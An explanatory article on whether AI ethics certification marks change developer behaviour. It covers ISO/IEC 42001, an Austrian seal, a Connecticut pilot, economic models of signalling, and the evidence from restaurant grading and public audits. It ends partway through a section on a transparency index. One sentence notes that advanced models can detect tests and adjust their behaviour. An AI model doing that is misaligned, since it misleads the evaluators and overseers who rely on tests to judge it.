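# Do ethics certification marks for AI systems change developer behaviour?

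## What is an ethics certification mark for an AI system?

An ethics certification mark for an AI system is a label or seal showing that an outside organisation has checked the system, or the company behind it, against a standard of fairness, transparency, safety or good governance. Developers usually choose to show these marks, and do so to business customers, public authorities and the general public. The marks are new, and the international standard behind the best-known certificate appeared in December 2023. An Austrian research centre launched its own seal in September 2026.

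### Terms

Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, system or organisation meets a stated standard. A certification body is an organisation that audits applicants and issues certificates, and a mark is a sign that certificate holders may display. Accreditation is official confirmation that a certification body is competent and impartial. A developer that states that it meets a standard, with no outside check, has made a self-declaration.

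In January 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it held a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote the standard. Schellman Compliance, a private certification body accredited by the American accreditor ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. The policy institute CEPA points out that ISO neither inspects companies nor awards certificates, so a buyer who sees the phrase "ISO-certified" learns which standard applies but not who did the checking.

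AI certificates also differ in what they cover. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its processes, including who answers for risks, how staff record decisions and what happens when something goes wrong, while a product certificate covers one identified product or system. ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a management-system certificate, and the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard does not certify products or services. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all hold the certificate, but CEPA notes that it does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias.

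A public score is a rating that outsiders publish about a developer, whether or not it applied for one. For example, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades leading AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The index shows a company's poor grades beside other companies' good ones, whereas a company that fails an audit for a certificate has no mark to show, and the public may never learn that it tried to get one.

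### From application to display

The Austrian seal, "Trustworthy AI – by Know Center", is a product certificate with published rules, so it is a convenient example to follow from start to finish. Know Center is a research centre in Graz that specialises in trustworthy AI and data science. Its *Trustworthy AI Assessment Guideline* (2026) sets out the conditions for the seal. *Erstes Gütesiegel für vertrauenswürdige KI vorgestellt* (2026), Know Center's press release for the launch in Vienna on 8 September, describes the procedure and the first case.

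The applicant first names the AI tool, service, model or system it wants assessed. Know Center then adapts the procedure to that application, examining more or less depending on how critical and complex the system is. Its assessors work either online or on site. They look at what data the application has, where it stores and processes them, the processes behind it and how the applicant puts the requirements into practice. The criteria fall into seven areas. The system should keep data safe and operate securely, give fair and traceable results, and leave humans in control of decisions. Know Center also considers energy use and other sustainability issues, economic viability, digital sovereignty and "digital humanism", the principle that AI should serve people. If the assessors find unresolved points, the applicant can work on them, and Know Center reassesses the affected criteria.

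In the second phase, the applicant writes a plan for checking its own system at set intervals, describes how it ensures that its staff know enough about AI, and confirms to Know Center that the checks take place. It must keep the records for five years. Know Center then issues a certificate and an identification number. The holder also needs a licence agreement with Know Center before it may put the seal on a product or in an advertisement. The seal is valid for 24 months, but Know Center can revoke it earlier.

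If a mark changes a system at all, it most likely does so when the developer corrects open points, and the first case offers a little evidence of this. IT-Kommunal, a technology firm, built an AI assistant for the Austrian Association of Cities that drafts, searches, summarises and transcribes documents for municipal offices. Ronald Sallmann, the association's chief digital officer, said at the launch that the process had shown the team where it needed to tighten things up. His remark is weak evidence, because he is also a managing director of IT-Kommunal and the press release names no change that the team made. The certified system was also a prototype, which about 300 municipal employees were still testing in a trial due to run until the end of 2026.

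Applicants pay to be certified. Know Center charges non-refundable fees for its Austrian seal. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires and pays a private certification body, which in turn pays an accreditor to assess it. Auditors therefore earn their income from the firms they judge, and accreditation exists partly to keep that dependence in check. The guideline for the Austrian seal provides for no accreditor. Know Center wrote the criteria, carries out the assessment, and decides at its own discretion whether to award or revoke the seal. The seal is Know Center's own initiative and has no official status from the Austrian state.

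### The main marks in late 2026

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. ANSI also lists an assessment of the AI systems' impact on individuals, groups and society, along with rules on data, security and the enforcement of the company's own AI policies. The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum fairness score for a model. The company sets its objectives, and the auditor checks that it has a working system for pursuing them.

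Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold the certificate, according to CEPA, though at least AWS, Google and Microsoft hold it only for parts of their AI operations. AWS obtained its certificate in November 2024 for four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A year later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit, a shorter check between the first audit and renewal, with no findings. Anthropic lists its certificate on a page about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and deals with its consumer products on a separate page. A certificate's scope can be narrow, so buyers have to read it to know what is covered.

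It is unclear how many organisations hold the certificate. Many private bodies issue it, and neither ANSI nor CEPA gives a total. Some individual certificates can be checked in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit. Its *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), dated October 2025, includes ISO/IEC 42001. *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025), a notice on ITWeb from the British Standards Institution (BSI), a large certification body, reports a BSI survey of business leaders in which 26% said their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard. Organisations can align with the standard without an auditor, so this figure does not show how many are certified.

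ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. AWS already had its certificate by then. In November 2025, ITWeb carried BSI's announcement that the national accreditors of the United Kingdom and the Netherlands had both accredited it to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Unaccredited firms were also advertising AI audits at the time.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional association, offers the IEEE CertifAIEd mark. Its product certificate is based on four criteria, which are transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The applicant's team first matches the criteria to the product's features and processes. IEEE-authorised assessors then evaluate the system, and a successful applicant may use the mark. IEEE also uses the CertifAIEd name for a certificate for individuals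 who take a course and pass an exam, so the name beside a company's may refer to an employee's training rather than a product. IEEE has a product registry and quotes a City of Vienna official about having a program certified, but doesn't state how many products it has certified.

The Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label is aimed at consumers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to rate it and nine other AI governance instruments as "strong", "partial" or "none" on several dimensions. Only the Swiss label was rated "strong" for market signalling, which is roughly whether outsiders can recognise the result and act on it. CertifAIEd was rated "partial" and ISO/IEC 42001 "none". None of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. The paper does not report how many holders the label has.

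Papakonstantinou and colleagues rate ISO/IEC 42001 "none", while CEPA describes the same certificate as AI's first global trust mark. They differ partly because CEPA has corporate customers in mind, who may ask a supplier for a certificate during a purchase, while Papakonstantinou and colleagues also want a signal that the public can read. The Digital Trust Council published their paper, which argues for a new kind of certification, so there is reason to treat its low ratings of existing schemes with some caution.

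The Austrian seal covers industrial policy as well as ethics. Under "digital sovereignty", Know Center expects a European company to carry out the research in Europe and wants applicants to avoid depending on individual large technology corporations. "Economic viability" concerns productivity. An applicant with a fair and safe system could still fall short on either criterion. When Know Center launched the seal, it had announced one holder, the municipal assistant.

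### Marks and the law

All of these marks are voluntary, but the CE marking is required by law. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must affix it to a high-risk AI system before selling it in the EU, to declare that the system meets the act's requirements. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as examples of high-risk uses. For most high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, the provider assesses the system itself, so the CE marking will often be based on a self-declaration. Other systems need assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. BSI is seeking that status.

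The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, and some papers from that year, including one by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, still give that date. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. The EU's Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

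Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard listed in the Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published one such standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still working on the rest. ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with that standard but gives no presumption of compliance, so a company certified to it may still need the EU assessment.

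The US state of Connecticut is trying another arrangement, a pilot in which the state approves the verifiers and developers choose whether to take part. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which the governor signed on 2 June 2026, sets up the pilot. The section takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031. The audit firm BABL AI gives a start date of 1 July 2027, but that date comes from Public Act 26-15, an earlier act whose version of the pilot the legislature repealed and replaced.

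The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. Each must name the harms it covers, propose an acceptable level of risk for each harm, and supply metrics and target levels. Verifiers must also have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, deployment context or intended use. Under the act, the verifiers draft the definitions and the department decides whether to approve each verifier, so five organisations could work to five different standards. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, instead describes the state as setting the safety goals. It also describes a "seal of approval", but section 47 provides for verification and "good standing" and mentions no seal.

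If a private party sues over personal injury or property damage that an AI model caused, the developer may present its verification as evidence, provided that the harm falls within the scope the state approved. In cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency, the verification is inadmissible and creates no presumption or defence. A developer also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, materially misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The state's commissioner of consumer protection can withdraw a verifier's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm that the verifier's programme was supposed to prevent, and the failure reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods.

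The department must evaluate the pilot by 31 December 2028, fifteen months after it opens. It must consult a policy institute at the University of Connecticut, which reports to the legislature a month later. The institute may consider how far the pilot met its targets for preventing harm and how much of the industry took part. The legislature did not require a comparison with developers that stayed out, so the evaluation could find good results among verified models without showing that verification caused them.

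## How could a mark change what developers do, and how would we know?

A mark can change a developer's conduct only if holding it is worth something. A mark is valuable mostly because buyers cannot see for themselves how carefully a developer built and tested an AI system.

### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof, in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), explained what can happen in such a market with the example of used cars. The owner knows whether a car is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad car, but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality of those on sale. Buyers then offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

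In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average quality of those cars is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them too, and the average car for sale is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2 and a buyer values it at 3*p*/4, which is always less than *p*, so no trade takes place. The market fails because only the owners know the quality of their cars. If they were as ignorant as the buyers, the average quality would be 1 and the cars could sell for between 1 and 1.5.

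Akerlof's argument about used cars, whose quality is fixed, also applies to AI systems, whose quality depends partly on how much developers spend. Where buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, so each seller has a reason to offer lower quality. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply the argument to AI. A firm that pays for safety teams and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) cannot charge more for the result if its competitors make the same claims in their marketing. Investors also have trouble telling these firms apart. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

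A careful developer could publish its own test results, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem. Regulators, plaintiffs and competitors can use a frank account of a system's weaknesses against the developer, and a firm that says little avoids that risk. Buyers also cannot verify the account.

A mark is supposed to let buyers rely on a trusted outsider's checks. Akerlof makes this point about schools, whose grades can help an employer find able workers, and adds that the certifying establishment "must be credible". A mark's credibility depends on who passes the audit. Suppose half of all applicants meet the standard and 95% of those pass. If 70% of the other applicants also pass, only 58% of the mark's holders meet the standard, so a buyer learns little from the mark. If 30% of the others pass, the figure is 76%.

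*Market Development* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), argued that certification could help create a market for trustworthy AI. It named two models, the Energy Star label for efficient appliances and the LEED rating for green buildings, and said that gaining enough legitimacy would be a major challenge. As evidence that these schemes work, it cited how widely companies use them and how much energy Energy Star reports having saved. However, wide use is not evidence of how many of the labelled appliances would have been made anyway.

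### The case for certifying AI, and two ways it can fail

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) draws on management research to explain which hidden qualities a certificate can reveal. Outsiders can discover some qualities, which the paper calls credence attributes, only through repeated observation or at great cost. Bias is one example, since a rejected job applicant cannot tell whether a CV-screening system is biased, but an assessor with thousands of results can. Outsiders cannot discover other qualities, called Potemkin attributes, however long they look. For example, an assessor needs inside information to find out whether a developer tested its system thoroughly before release.

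Once outsiders can see a developer's practices, the developer gets credit for good ones and risks exposure for bad ones. Cihon and colleagues expect voluntary certification to work where customers ask for it, and suggest governments can strengthen the incentive through liability law or tax credits. They report that mandatory programmes achieve higher compliance, although some studies find voluntary ones more cost-effective.

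Cihon and colleagues also warn of symbolic adoption, in which a developer meets the standard on paper without changing its practice. This can happen when a certification body passes applicants that do not meet its criteria. They recommend continuous assessment by qualified, independent assessors who collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. They also want failure to have serious consequences and the assessment to be light enough not to deter good developers. These recommendations are hard to combine, since repeated evidence gathering burdens all developers, including the good ones.

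Certification can also fail even when every holder honestly meets the criteria, because the criteria may not serve the goal. For instance, a rule requiring developers to use a particular diverse dataset would hold them back once a better one appeared. A performance standard might lead them to use more computing power and so more energy.

Cihon and colleagues are optimistic that well-designed programmes change corporate practice, but their evidence only weakly supports this. They rely largely on studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. Certified companies were more likely to have environmental management practices, and companies with those practices had better environmental results. Both findings are correlations, and could reflect that some companies already cared more about the environment. Cihon and colleagues had no results from AI certification. Of the seven AI programmes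 they reviewed, several were still proposals or under development, and Malta's, launched in 2020, had received no applications. None of the seven certified management processes, a gap that ISO/IEC 42001 has since filled.

### Should a mark certify processes or outcomes?

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think that existing schemes check a system's outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates under controlled conditions, when they should check its outcomes, meaning its effects on people once it is in use. A model with good scores may still do harm, or no good, in a real workplace. Advanced models are also increasingly able to detect tests and adjust their behaviour. A test before release covers a single moment, while the system's inputs and uses keep changing.

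Their comparison of ten governance instruments supports the argument up to a point. These are the ratings for the four that developers or buyers of AI are likeliest to meet as a mark or a legal requirement:

| Dimension | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd | Digital Trust Label | EU AI Act (high-risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Measurement | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
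| Assurance | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Lifecycle | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Market signal | None | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Credibility | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Legitimacy | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

None of the ten instruments was rated "strong" for impact. But the ratings cover only each instrument's written requirements, so a high or low rating doesn't show whether a scheme improved its holders' systems.

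The paper proposes a certificate with several tiers, like LEED's four levels. Developers could reach the lowest tier with evidence many already have, such as evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence that the system benefits the people it serves. Papakonstantinou and colleagues expect this to affect developers' conduct because organisations invest in what gets measured.

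As the paper acknowledges, nobody has a mature and widely accepted set of measures for such benefits. Outcomes also depend on the customer. A hospital can get poor results from a good diagnostic tool by ignoring its warnings, and the developer can do little about that. An auditor who certified a benefit would have to show that the system caused it, which is hard for reasons given below.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues regard buyers' indifference to certification as perhaps the most practical objection, since many buyers decide on price, convenience, speed or brand. They propose writing certification into procurement rules, insurance pricing and investors' checks. They point to SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data, which spread after corporate customers began to demand it from suppliers. A voluntary certificate can become hard to avoid in this way, but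 the spread of SOC 2 doesn't show whether suppliers' security improved.

### When does a mark change a developer's decision?

These arguments come down to a choice that a developer can make with a simple calculation. Let *B* be the benefit of holding the mark, such as extra sales, and *c* the cost of a real change in practice. Let *q*₁ be the chance of passing the audit with that change and *q*₀ the chance of passing without it. A developer that changes can expect *q*₁*B* − *c*, and one that applies without changing can expect *q*₀*B*. Both pay the same application fee, so it makes no difference to the comparison. A developer moved only by the mark therefore changes if:

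*B*(*q*₁ − *q*₀) > *c*

Suppose the mark is worth €500,000, real change costs €200,000, and a developer that changes has a 95% chance of passing the audit. If the audit is lax and an unchanged developer has a 70% chance, changing raises the expected value of applying by €500,000 × 0.25, or €125,000. That is less than the cost, so the developer applies and changes nothing. If a stricter audit cuts the unchanged developer's chance to 30%, the gain from changing is €500,000 × 0.65, or €325,000, and the developer changes. With these figures, changing is worthwhile only when the chance of passing without it is below 55%.

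The left-hand side is also the most the mark can lead a developer to spend. Under the lax audit, the developer would still make improvements costing less than €125,000 if those improvements raised its chance of passing to 95%. With a lax mark, developers may therefore improve documentation and make small repairs but leave expensive problems unfixed.

A more valuable mark can make up for a lax audit. With a 70% chance of passing unchanged, the developer in the example would make the €200,000 change if the mark were worth more than €800,000. A penalty for failing has the same effect. If a failed audit costs the developer *F* in lost reputation or business, the condition becomes (*B* + *F*)(*q*₁ − *q*₀) > *c*, and a penalty above €300,000 would be enough. Cihon and colleagues advise making failure costly for this reason. Existing marks mostly lack such a penalty, since a failed application can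 stay secret.

The value of the mark and the strictness of the audit also affect each other. Buyers who discover that an audit is lax have less reason to pay for the mark, so *B* falls as *q*₀ rises, and both weaken the developer's incentive to change. Until then, a developer can profit from the mark without improving anything.

Suppose a developer already complies, having made the change for other reasons. It has nothing further to spend, and its 95% chance of passing is worth €475,000, so it applies and receives the mark. The certificate is accurate and buyers may find it useful, but it has no effect on how the developer builds AI. If all applicants were like this one, every holder would meet the standard without the mark having changed anyone's conduct.

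The formula leaves out one way that certification can change behaviour. An assessor may find a fault that the developer did not know about and would have corrected without the mark if it had known. In that case the audit matters more than the mark, and a confidential review might have worked just as well.

### Selection and causal effects

The main obstacle to measuring what marks do is that the developers who apply may be the ones who already comply. Suppose careful developers have two serious incidents a year and careless ones have six, and only the careful ones apply for a mark. Certified developers will then have a third as many incidents as the rest, even though certification prevented none. This selection effect can also run the other way. If the least trustworthy firms are the most eager to obtain a mark, as research on privacy seals suggests can happen, certified firms may look worse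 than others even if the mark improved them.

Comparing the same developers before and after certification removes lasting differences between firms, but incidents might have fallen anyway because tools improved or a new law came in. Researchers therefore subtract the change among uncertified developers from the change among certified ones, a method called difference-in-differences. If yearly incidents fell from ten to six among certified developers and from ten to seven among uncertified ones, the estimated effect would be one fewer incident a year, instead of four. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without certification. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the groups had similar trends in earlier years.

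Random assignment gives firmer evidence. If a lottery decides who undergoes certification first, careful and careless developers should be spread evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences, and outside events should affect the groups alike. Researchers can also randomise the conditions auditors work under, as one trial did with their incentives. A study of restaurants shows how much can go wrong without a lottery, even with good data and a control group.

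### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to require restaurants to display their hygiene inspection grades on cards in their windows, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but now customers could see the results at the door. Unlike AI developers, who can choose whether to seek a mark, every restaurant received a grade card after an inspection. Some cities in the county adopted the rule late, and until then restaurants there could choose whether to show the card.

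In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied restaurant hygiene grade cards. They expected restaurants to improve if doing so cost less than they would gain from higher demand, which is the decision rule above without the uncertainty about passing. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. An A grade brought in 5% more revenue than a B, whereas hygiene scores had not affected revenue before the cards. Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so they also looked at hospital admissions and found that the cards reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

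The result became very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after its publication. Officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Ho and colleagues had themselves relied on the finding while designing a trial in Seattle. They then extended the hospital data from the original study's 1995 to 1999 to cover 1983 to 2009, and added official illness reports.

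The longer record includes one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It struck the south of the state before restaurant grading began, and contaminated eggs from one large ranch appear to have been the main cause. Cases were already falling when grading began. In 1998, reported salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. Jin and Leslie's control group was the rest of California, including the north, where the outbreak had not taken hold, so part of the difference they found was due to the end of the outbreak.

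Ho and colleagues tested this by running the original analysis as though the other southern counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had changed its grading policy, yet the analysis produced an apparent effect as large as the one in Los Angeles. When they used those counties as the control group, the Los Angeles effect disappeared, because admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by about 17% in both Los Angeles and the other southern counties.

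Ho and colleagues also found an error in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive disorders as a second control, and their model assumed that these and foodborne illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. One was rising and the other falling, which made the effect of the cards look larger. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's findings on inspection scores and revenue, so those still stand.

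Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in print that admissions had declined in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They conceded that the decline was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in the surrounding counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, considered this unlikely. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as New York is from Hartford. Inspectors also needed months to visit the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. Instead, the drop appeared everywhere in the first quarter of 1998, as part of a decline that began in 1994.

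The critics' case is stronger, and the 20% figure is no longer good evidence that grades prevent illness. The cards may still have had an effect. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues noted that the corrected methods lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects, because a few outbreaks account for so many of the cases.

### A trial with random assignment

Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, ran the Seattle trial with King County, which includes the city, when the county introduced restaurant grades in 2017. For political reasons, the county could not leave any area out, so the researchers randomised the order in which four areas received the grades and used the areas still waiting as the control group. They drew the boundaries so that the areas had similar histories of foodborne illness. Randomising individual restaurants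 would not have worked, because health officials can rarely trace an illness to one kitchen. Of 3,280 consumer complaints between 2011 and 2016, laboratory tests linked 21 to a restaurant.

The grades had no appreciable effect on foodborne illness or hospitalisation. A separate team, trained by the US Food and Drug Administration, watched restaurants for 18 months without grading them and found no appreciable change in how staff handled food. But the county's own inspectors may have become less likely to record critical violations for the same practices. Anyone who relied on inspection results alone could have mistaken this leniency for better hygiene. Audit scores for AI developers have the same weakness if the body that awards the mark also supplies the data on whether the mark works.

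Timing can also mislead. King County decided on grading around the time of large outbreaks in 2015, including one linked to the restaurant chain Chipotle. After an unusually bad year, illness tends to fall back towards its normal level whatever the government does, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. A certification scheme that an industry adopts after a scandal would look more effective than it was for the same reason.

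Grades may have more effect when customers see them while making a choice. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that carried the warning were less likely to receive a second one. Customers' response is plausible evidence that such scores have commercial value. The improvement among restaurants is less certain, because it depends on the city's inspections and the worst performers tend to score better next time anyway.

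An AI certification body could copy the King County design if it had more applicants than it could assess at once. It would draw lots to decide which developers to audit first, and independent testers would examine the systems of both the audited developers and those still waiting. Since everyone in the comparison had applied, a difference in eagerness to be certified could not explain the result. The main weakness is that developers on the waiting list might start improving their systems in preparation, so the comparison would understate the mark's effect.

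## Have marks, scores and required audits changed how AI is built?

No published study seems to have used a control group to test whether certification changes how developers build AI. The direct evidence on certificates is one set of interviews and one pilot, each reported by an organisation that also certifies AI. There is better evidence on public scores, because researchers have graded some of the same AI companies three times since 2023.

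### Early adopters of ISO/IEC 42001

BSI, which sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001, held 16 in-depth interviews with compliance officers, information security managers, engineers and technical advisers at early adopters of the standard. *Lessons from businesses adopting the world’s first AI Management System standard*, by BSI's Julian Adams, lists five benefits the interviewees saw, but little of this describes effects that had already occurred. Interviewees found the standard useful as a checklist for spotting gaps in their procedures, and those with mature procedures valued it as confirmation of them. The last post in the series, published by the AI Standards Hub, adds that the standard had helped businesses consider all the types of AI they used.

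The other benefits were mostly expectations. Interviewees thought that following the standard would give them an advantage over competitors, prepare them for regulation, reassure customers, and make staff and suppliers more accountable. Most thought they would probably apply for certification as the standard matured, which suggests that few had a certificate yet. Their answers are therefore about the standard itself, so it is still unclear what an audit or a mark would add.

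In *Lessons from businesses on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 in practice*, Adams reports that most interviewees thought the standard would require them to adjust existing processes but not to create a new management system. Many of their organisations already followed ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for information security, or ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, and some regarded AI as just another risk to control. Many expected to comply with the "spirit" of ISO/IEC 42001. Making few changes may be sensible, since the three standards share a structure and much of their wording. It could equally be the start of symbolic adoption, and the interviews were held too early to show which it is.

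Real change requires oversight of AI systems, which some interviewees warned could take up a lot of resources. Organisations also had little data for setting benchmarks of acceptable risk, and without a benchmark a company can set itself an easy target and still pass the audit. Both problems affect whether a certificate would change a product. The posts on benefits, implementation and responsible use mention no AI system that a company altered, delayed or withdrew. The interviewees also said their organisations had a strong culture of compliance, so any good practice among them could reflect the kind of organisation that took part rather than an effect of certification.

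### A pilot at a Canadian bank

In 2023 the Standards Council of Canada, which accredits standards organisations, ran a pilot of AI certification. Part of the pilot assessed a single system at ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta. The system, Next Best Conversation, recommends topics for staff to raise with customers. The Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit, supplied the certification scheme and carried out the assessment. *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* is the institute's own account of the assessment.

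The institute first adapted its scheme to the system. It used ATB's documents to map the setting and the people the system might affect, and checked the result with specialists. ATB then answered a list of questions and sent supporting documents, and the institute asked for more when something was unclear. FAIRLY AI, a company that sells compliance software, helped test the controls that needed extra expertise. Finally, the institute scored ATB's answers and documents and gave the system a provisional certificate.

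The institute says the pilot improved its certification scheme and its guidance to members, but it reports no change to the bank's system, perhaps because none was needed. The institute had helped ATB, one of its members, build its responsible AI practice, and calls the bank an ideal candidate because that practice was already mature. The pilot had two stated aims, to show that the procedure was workable and to share what the participants learned. It could meet the first with a bank like ATB, but testing whether certification changes conduct would have required some banks with weaker practices and a record of how their systems performed beforehand.

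*Context-specific certification of AI systems*, a journal article with a case study of a certification pilot in the financial industry, proposes this kind of outside assessment as a stopgap until regulation catches up with the technology. To fill that role, a certificate would have to improve systems at organisations that no regulator has yet pushed to improve, and ATB was a poor test of whether one could.

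### Labels that mention energy

A label may also influence developers by drawing their attention to something they would otherwise ignore. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) explored this by interviewing 16 people who work with AI, including software developers, a data scientist and a maintenance manager. They showed each person labels for two image classifiers (programs that identify what a picture contains). The labels were modelled on the EU's energy labels for household appliances.

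Each label had an overall letter grade and colour-coded icons for accuracy, robustness, running time and energy use. The first classifier got an A. It was right 63% of the time and used about 0.6 watt-seconds of energy per image. The second got a C. It was right 81% of the time but used about 1.6 watt-seconds per image. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the model with the worse grade.

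Before seeing the labels, the participants discussed what they needed from AI in general and made 15 comments about the quality of its predictions. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues write in the later conference version of the study that resource efficiency hardly came up at that stage. After seeing the labels, participants mentioned energy and resource use 20 times, as often as accuracy. Some talked about trading one against the other, and one said they would have to accept a higher power draw when accuracy was key.

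Fischer and colleagues conclude that labels can nudge people towards more sustainable choices, but their interviews support a narrower claim. The researchers had asked participants to rate the importance of the label's four properties, including energy, so it is unsurprising that participants mentioned it. No comparison group saw a label without energy on it, and the researchers did not check whether participants later chose or trained more efficient models at work. Five participants had worked with at least one of the researchers before, and Fischer had helped to develop the labels.

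Still, the result is plausible, and it matters for the design of marks. If people discuss whatever a label shows, the choice of criteria partly determines what a development team discusses. A label with a fairness score might prompt questions about fairness, while properties the label leaves out would get less attention.

### Public audits of face recognition

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from two unsolicited audits described in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and found that they worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested those three companies' systems and also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos. IBM,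 Microsoft and Megvii had narrowed the gaps considerably, while the gaps in Amazon's and Kairos's systems were about as large as those found in the first three companies' systems in 2017.

If the gaps had narrowed because the technology was improving everywhere, Amazon and Kairos should have benefited too. The difference suggests that being named in public led the first three companies to act. This evidence is only suggestive, because two companies make a small control group and nobody had tested them the year before, so they may have started from a worse position. The researchers measured the systems' own errors, so better paperwork could not have produced the improvement, but the three companies may have tuned their systems to a test they now knew.

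The Ranking Digital Rights Index, a broader score, grades large technology companies on their policies for privacy and freedom of expression. Its 2018 edition covered 26 companies. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Kogen read the organisation's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Interviews can show how a score works inside a company, for example by giving employees an argument for a change they already wanted, but they are less good at showing what the company would have done without the score.

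### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index publicly scores companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities run it. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses, and each yes earns a point. About a third of the questions concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. The rest cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and what happens after release. Two researchers score every answer separately and settle their disagreements, and companies can contest the draft scores.

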